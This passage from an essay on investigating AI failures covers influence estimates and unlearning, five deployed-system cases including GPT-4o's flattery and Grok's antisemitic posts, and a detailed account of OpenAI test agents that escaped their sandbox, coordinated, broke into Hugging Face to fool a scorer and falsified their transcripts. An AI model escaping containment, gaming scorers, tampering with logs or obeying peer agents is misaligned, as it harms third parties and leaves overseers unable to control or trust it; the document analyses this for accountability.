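The most direct way to find out whether certain training data caused a failure is to retrain the model without them and see whether the failure disappears. If it does, the developer has also repaired the model. The obstacle is the cost of retraining. Suppose a vendor trained the shop's agent on 64 batches of examples, one of which taught it to read dates month first, and each new training run costs $2,000. Removing one batch at a time could take 64 runs and cost $128,000. Removing half of the remaining suspect batches each time would take only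 six runs and cost $12,000.

This shortcut assumes that only one batch caused the failure. If two batches each taught the agent to misread dates, removing only one will not stop the misreading, just as correcting one of two independent errors did not save the refund. The vendor may also need to repeat each run, because training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. For the largest models, a single extra training run from scratch may cost more than anyone would pay to explain a failure.

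Influence estimates are a way to guess the result without training the model again. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. For a training example *z* and some measure *f* of the model's behaviour, the influence of *z* is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on *z*, and each ∇ is the rate at which a quantity changes as the parameters change. H describes how the average of L over all the training examples curves around the trained model. I(z) is the rate at which *f* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training, so with N examples, removing *z* should change *f* by about −I(z)/N.

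Suppose a model predicts delivery times by averaging five past deliveries, which took 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 days. It predicts 4 days. If L is half the squared error, the influence of the slow delivery on the prediction is 10 − 4 = 6. The formula estimates that removing this delivery would lower the prediction by 6/5 = 1.2 days, to 2.8. Removing it actually lowers the prediction to 2.5 days. The formula correctly identifies the slow delivery as the most influential but underestimates its effect.

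The errors can be much larger for neural networks, partly because the formula assumes that training has found the best possible parameters, which it rarely does. Researchers also have to approximate H, because for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion rows and a billion columns. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many texts. In such cases, there may be no small batch of data to blame or remove.

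An influence estimate is therefore better for choosing which training examples to test than for proving that they caused a failure. The developer can then run a removal experiment on only those examples, or use a smaller model, though a smaller model might not fail in the same way. Sometimes an ordinary search is enough. The agents that investigated the hidden objective often found the invented documents almost at once by searching the early training data for "reward model", but this worked only because they had the right search term.

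Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of bad data without retraining the whole model. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model could then pass a test that only checks whether it still answers the original questions, even though a different prompt might bring the knowledge back.

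### Repairs without a known cause

Developers can sometimes repair a model without finding the cause of the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce 10 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the model for about half an hour at a time, and looked for changes that improved its scores on several safety benchmarks without making it much less capable.

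The best methods significantly reduced all 10 kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents may have had theories about why the model misbehaved, but nobody had to confirm a theory before accepting a repair that worked.

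This is good evidence against the claim that developers must explain a failure before they can fix it, since it meets the second half of the test without the first. However, each of these 10 failures already had a public benchmark, so someone had noticed it, described it and written questions that reveal it. There is no such benchmark when a model first answers an English prompt in Russian, or when an agent refuses one customer a refund for a kettle. To build one, an investigator may need at least a rough idea of the cause to know which other cases to include.

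## Accident inquiries and court cases about deployed systems

When a system in public use fails, investigators, courts and companies have to decide how much explanation is enough. In five well-known cases from 2018 to 2025, they attributed the failure to the software's design, instructions or training, or to the people who ran it, or they gave no explanation. None of them traced the failure to a model's internal computations.

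### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Uber gave investigators a comprehensive record of the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from this record.

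| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software classifies her as a vehicle, then alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle and again assumes she is standing still |
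| 2.5 | It predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It sees a bicycle directly in the car's path, too late to steer around it, and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

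The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. It also wasn't designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for them. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Vasquez received no alert when the pause began, and the car travelled almost 19 metres during the pause. Even then the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash altogether.

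This explanation can be used to predict when the failure would happen again. The same software would probably have misjudged anyone else who crossed the road mid-block while its classification of them kept changing. But the NTSB doesn't explain why the classification kept changing. It calls identifying objects challenging for any automated driving system, and asks why Uber had so little protection against a mistake it should have expected.

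The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off during automated driving because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

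Uber had also removed a human safeguard about five months before the crash, when it stopped putting a second employee in each test car. Inward-facing cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. In less than a year, their occasional checks had still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions, to allow for people crossing mid-block and to brake without a pause. In a simulation, a later version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most. Uber also moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put two people in each car, and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour.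 The software changes depended on knowing what the software had done wrong, but a lower speed and a second person would have reduced the danger whatever the cause.

### Vasquez and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, but it does identify a probable cause. In this case, it found that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

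The criminal process assigned responsibility to fewer parties. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In a March 2019 letter, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

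Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the case to illustrate what she calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

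Elish's older example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water remained, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. By contrast, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its software and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning, and that the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry.

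Vasquez's case fits only part of this definition. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez also broke a rule Uber had taught her, against using phones, and it is fair to blame her for that.

But Uber had made Vasquez's attention the main protection against a crash, and people are very poor at watching for rare failures. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. In the terms of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, she had the authority to take over, but the job undermined her ability to do so. Her lawyer argued that a crash had been "not a question of if but when". The people who had chosen the pause, switched off Volvo's brakes and removed the second employee faced no charges. Vasquez deserved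 some of the blame, but she was the only person the criminal courts punished, and that part of the case fits Elish's description well.

A deeper explanation of the software would probably not have changed this outcome. The evidence about Uber's role came from its design decisions and staffing records, which people could understand without knowing how the model classified objects. The timing of the evidence may have mattered more. Elish recounts that, within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault.

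Even this unusually full record did not settle what Vasquez was looking at. Uber had recorded the car's behaviour far more thoroughly than the driver's, and her personal phone was out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded from the phone's position and from streaming records that she had been watching a television show on it. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone.

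### Recovered data in Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the blame differently after another crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

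Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla, which said it did not have crucial data about the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs hired a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found the data, marked for deletion, within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes Thadani and Siddiqui's finding that the computer also contained confirmation that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision within moments of the crash. Tesla later said in court that it did have the data.

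The victims could reconstruct the crash only because the car's computer survived and they found someone who could read it. Marta, the flat owner with the burst tank, could instead have relied on the European Union's presumption against makers that withhold evidence.

In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was the nearest human and had plainly been careless, but he did not become a moral crumple zone. One reason is that a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, whereas a criminal court must find each defendant guilty or not guilty.

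The plaintiffs did not have to explain how Autopilot's software had interpreted the road ahead. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The first is an example of control by limits, because Autopilot doesn't need to recognise every hazard on unsuitable roads if drivers can't engage it there.

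The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with the appeals court in support of Tesla, disputes that these omissions were defects. It argues that none of the three features was standard in 2019 and that no car then in existence would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop suddenly for imaginary threats, and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator.

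The point about the accelerator is a good objection to the claim about braking, but a weaker one to the claim about where drivers could use Autopilot. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road and left the phone on the floor, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. No record of the car's computations could show which he would have done.

The verdict requires Tesla to pay damages but not to change its cars. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending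 in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), was last updated.

### Air Canada's unexplained chatbot

Jake Moffatt, the bereaved passenger who won damages from Air Canada, had much less evidence. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

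Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

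Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed. It also provided no figures for the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted the figure that Moffatt said an employee had given over the telephone.

The tribunal could decide Moffatt's case without knowing how the chatbot worked, but the cause of the error matters for other customers. If an employee had typed an outdated policy into a fixed script, correcting one sentence would solve the problem. If a language model had composed the answer, it might give the next customer the same wrong answer in different words, or a different wrong answer about baggage. The decision does not identify the cause or how many other passengers received the same advice. Moffatt could also easily have lost without the screenshot, because the tribunal would have had to weigh a customer's memory of the conversation against whatever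 the airline chose to produce.

### Two chatbots that their makers explained

In 2025, two AI companies published explanations of failures that millions of people could see. The first involved GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

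In a statement on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI also explained in the statement why it had released the update. Its automated tests and trials with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and chose to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

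Restoring the old version of ChatGPT would have stopped the flattery whatever had caused it, so OpenAI did not need its theory about rewards to make the repair. The theory matters for the next update, but OpenAI did not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward.

The second failure came on 8 July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for about 16 hours. The update added instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, and to be engaging. When users posted extremist remarks, Grok responded with similar ones. xAI said it had removed the old code behind the update and redesigned the system to prevent further abuse.

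xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions and removing some of them. This is a better test than any OpenAI reported, but xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders had to take its word for them.

The company also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is true only in a limited sense. The instructions may have made the difference between Grok's behaviour on 7 July and on 8 July, but a different model given the same instructions might have been rude without praising Hitler. Something Grok's model had learned must have contributed too. An explanation that mentions only the instructions doesn't show which other instructions would have the same effect.

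xAI had reason to look further. In May 2025, Grok had begun bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and promised to publish the instructions and prevent employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, harmful instructions reached Grok through an update to its code. Like Knight Capital's response to its loss in 2011, the first repair dealt with how one particular mistake had happened. It did not deal with how readily Grok would act on a bad instruction from any source.

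### How deep the explanations went

| Case | Main record | Depth of the explanation | Who was responsible | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Sensor data and video from the car | Software design, staffing and supervision | Vasquez, by criminal conviction; Uber settled with the family | Software, staffing, supervision and top speed |
| Tesla | Data recovered from the car | The driver's actions and missing safety features | McGee 67 percent, Tesla 33 percent, under appeal | The verdict required no change |
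| Air Canada | The customer's screenshot | None | The airline | The airline said it had noted the issue |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's own training and test records | Training rewards and the decision to release | OpenAI, by its own admission | Earlier version restored, stricter release process |
| Grok | Public posts and xAI's own records | The chatbot's instructions | xAI, by its own admission | Instructions and code |

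Uber, OpenAI and xAI, the companies in three of the five cases, each treated a change to instructions, training, software design or procedure as enough to put the system back into use. In the two civil cases, the courts had to decide only whether the company had been careless or its product defective. These cases support the view that companies can often repair a system, and courts can assign responsibility, without explaining a model's internals.

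These cases give less support to the view that such an account would have been useless. In each of the three repaired systems, the explanation left open a question that matters for the next failure: why the Uber software kept changing its classification, how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the flattery, and why Grok's model took its instructions as far as it did. Uber's engineers could make the first question less important by having the software remember an object's position regardless of how it classified the object. It is harder to design a chatbot so that its character doesn't matter. Interpretability tools, which OpenAI's researchers have used to trace malicious answers to a few features in a model, might have helped with the last two questions, but neither company reported using them for these failures.

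### Failures that never reach an inquiry

These cases are also a biased sample of failures, since each became well known partly because someone had a usable record. Uber's car recorded almost everything, Moffatt took a screenshot, and Grok made its remarks in public. A failure that leaves no record is unlikely to lead to a court decision or an official report, however serious it was.

The selection probably also favours simple causes. A company that finds a bad line in its instructions can publish an explanation and announce a repair, while one that has searched for weeks without finding a cause has less to publish and more reason to keep quiet. Suppose that 60 of 100 failures come from faulty instructions, training data or procedures, and that companies publicly explain half of these. Suppose also that the other 40 can be understood only by studying the model's internals, and that companies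 publicly explain one in ten of these. The public would then see 30 explanations of the first kind and four of the second, so simple causes would seem to account for 88 percent of failures when the true figure was 60 percent.

In 2018 the NTSB had few tools for explaining why a learned model misclassified a pedestrian, so the lack of such an explanation in its report is weak evidence about whether one would have helped.

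Benavides's case almost dropped out of the sample too. If the car's computer had burned, or the plaintiffs had accepted that the data was gone, they would have had much less to show a jury about what the car did. Most failures are more like the kettle refund. If the shop deletes its conversations every night and the customer takes no screenshot, nobody will ever count her refusal as either an explained or an unexplainable failure.

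## The investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had kept more records than any team could read, and its agents had falsified a few of them. Outside investigators still reconstructed most of the attack within weeks, but it has been much harder to explain why the agents were willing to carry it out.

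### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. During a training run on 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents on a software service they all used. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet.

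OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that its staff saw parts of this several times.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
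| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the shared service fail, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weakness and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
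| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

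The people who responded to the alert on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of the programmers and commanders, in which one group understands the weapon and another feels responsible for it. Telling the leaders what their colleagues had already reconstructed would have corrected this, without anyone having to explain the model.

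The repair in early July fixed one weakness in one service, and within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet by another route. Anyone who knew that agents had spent weeks looking for ways out would have expected them to try again, even without knowing why they did it. OpenAI could also have prevented the attack by keeping the tests switched off until it had a second, independent barrier around them. But it had little reason to do that while it thought it was dealing with an ordinary security flaw.

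OpenAI identified its agents partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had to compare their records to establish who was responsible, because neither company's records were enough on their own.

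OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June. The faster shutdown tools that OpenAI was developing by August would not have stopped a test that staff had decided to leave running.

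### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company to investigate seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed.

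METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its written reasoning. Many transcripts contained millions of words or word fragments. If the average was 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all.

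The investigators therefore had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They might ask the agents to search every transcript for attempts to warn a human, rate what they found, and pick out passages for a person to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000.

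The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

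Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but most of those with doubts went ahead. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigation found between three and six agents that had considered warning a human, and none that had tried.

### What the fuller data changed

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more during the first visit. The complete copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first report, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

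On their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favoured agents that had done something conspicuous.

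OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators had already seen. This time the set included every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board during the week in question. The investigators repeated their test on another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They concluded that their records covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

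The larger set showed the investigators that a word in many messages, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of the agent that was handing out assignments. They could now follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it, and work out how the larger projects had developed. They also discovered that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their own transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

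These discoveries resulted from a change in how the investigators searched as well as from more data. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the final set of transcripts. If the roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit were similar, about 20 of them also contained falsified entries, but the investigators' search for deception at that stage found none of them. They found the falsified entries after following up the results of that search and designing another specifically for tampering.

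According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The final report also corrects the many news stories that said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

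The two accounts suggest different precautions. Hiding the answers could protect OpenAI if the agents were looking for them, but it would have achieved little if the agents were trying to fool a scorer, because they could already produce the answers.

OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, although it also says that agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they were thinking about the scorer. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

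### Obstacles to the inquiry

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and it told METR that even its own researchers could not use the model. This was a sensible limit on a dangerous system, but it prevented the most direct test of an explanation. With access, investigators could have given the model a solvable task, or told it how the scorer worked, and checked whether it still tried to get out. A company could allow such experiments inside a much stronger barrier, but it would need good reason to trust that barrier after the first one had failed.

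The agents' training was out of scope. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period.

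Technical resets had erased some records of the agents' recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated times from moments when an agent had happened to look up the date. A small share of the agents' communication took place outside the main message board.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, which recorded an action or result that differed from what had really happened. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, such as a command that should have printed one word and appeared to print another. They didn't find any agent that had falsified an entry to hide something important, or that had erased a past entry. But they acknowledge that successful tampering could, by design, be undetectable from the transcript.

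The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely thought about human readers. They also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is mainly why anyone could discover their motives. Later agents may be less open, especially if training teaches them that somebody reads what they write.

The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered some of the attackers. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software and had labelled it a routine diagnostic, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying,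 because other agents had approved the change.

The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but say they might have missed some. Using a model from another company would have reduced the risk of a shared bias, but not the risk of mistakes.

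These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Findings about the number of agents on the message board and the order of the main events are based on messages, timestamps and Hugging Face's own records, which can be checked against one another. Findings about the agents' motives depend much more on how an AI system interpreted long and often cryptic reasoning.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

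The evidence about hard tasks is the most striking. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22 percent of the tasks in the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board. METR independently reached a similar view, and reports that the designers of ExploitGym think 30 to 40 percent of the target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way.

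This is good evidence that hard tasks contributed, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. Agents that can't solve their tasks run longer, so they have more chances to find the board. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving some agents impossible tasks with a short time limit and others solvable tasks that take days.

To find the origin of the behaviour, OpenAI had AI monitors search the records of past training runs. The monitors found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended shortcuts during a run that contributed to the main research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication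 had become more common during training. It believes this began when agents carried over habits from exercises in which they were supposed to collaborate.

These trends are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but they could also have other causes, because many things change over a training run, including how capable the model is. OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July. It does not report retraining a model without the rewarded shortcuts to see whether the behaviour disappeared. That would have been the more direct test, as it was for the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

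The fourth pattern is clear in individual transcripts. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. That explains this step better than persistence does, and it suggests a specific repair, training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. OpenAI says it is now building such training.

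OpenAI tested one way of changing the behaviour by running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. The models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't show which of the four patterns mattered most. The reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent can share what it discovers with all the others.

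### What nobody has explained

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped simultaneously, including all those that METR had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, but it does not know what the process was or why it happened then. The inquiry therefore established in great detail how the attack began and spread, but not what ended most of it. If the cause was a routine technical event, the attack shrank without anyone at OpenAI deciding to stop it.

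OpenAI also left the exact instructions it gave its agents out of its report, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR says the instructions told agents to use only the intended method and warned that other methods would fail. Outsiders can't tell whether the exact wording encouraged agents to keep going whatever the consequences.

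It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to other failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks. Earlier in 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Impossible tasks and message boards can't fully explain these incidents if many of the agents had solvable tasks and no contact with other agents.

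OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company, but its report only partly explains who within it was responsible. The report refers to the people involved by role, such as "on-call response staff", and says that the company is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. METR could not examine this because the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope. Blaming the staff who let the test continue on 27 June would be unfair without knowing what they had been told about the message board, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what they would have risked by doing so.

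### What a root-cause inquiry needs

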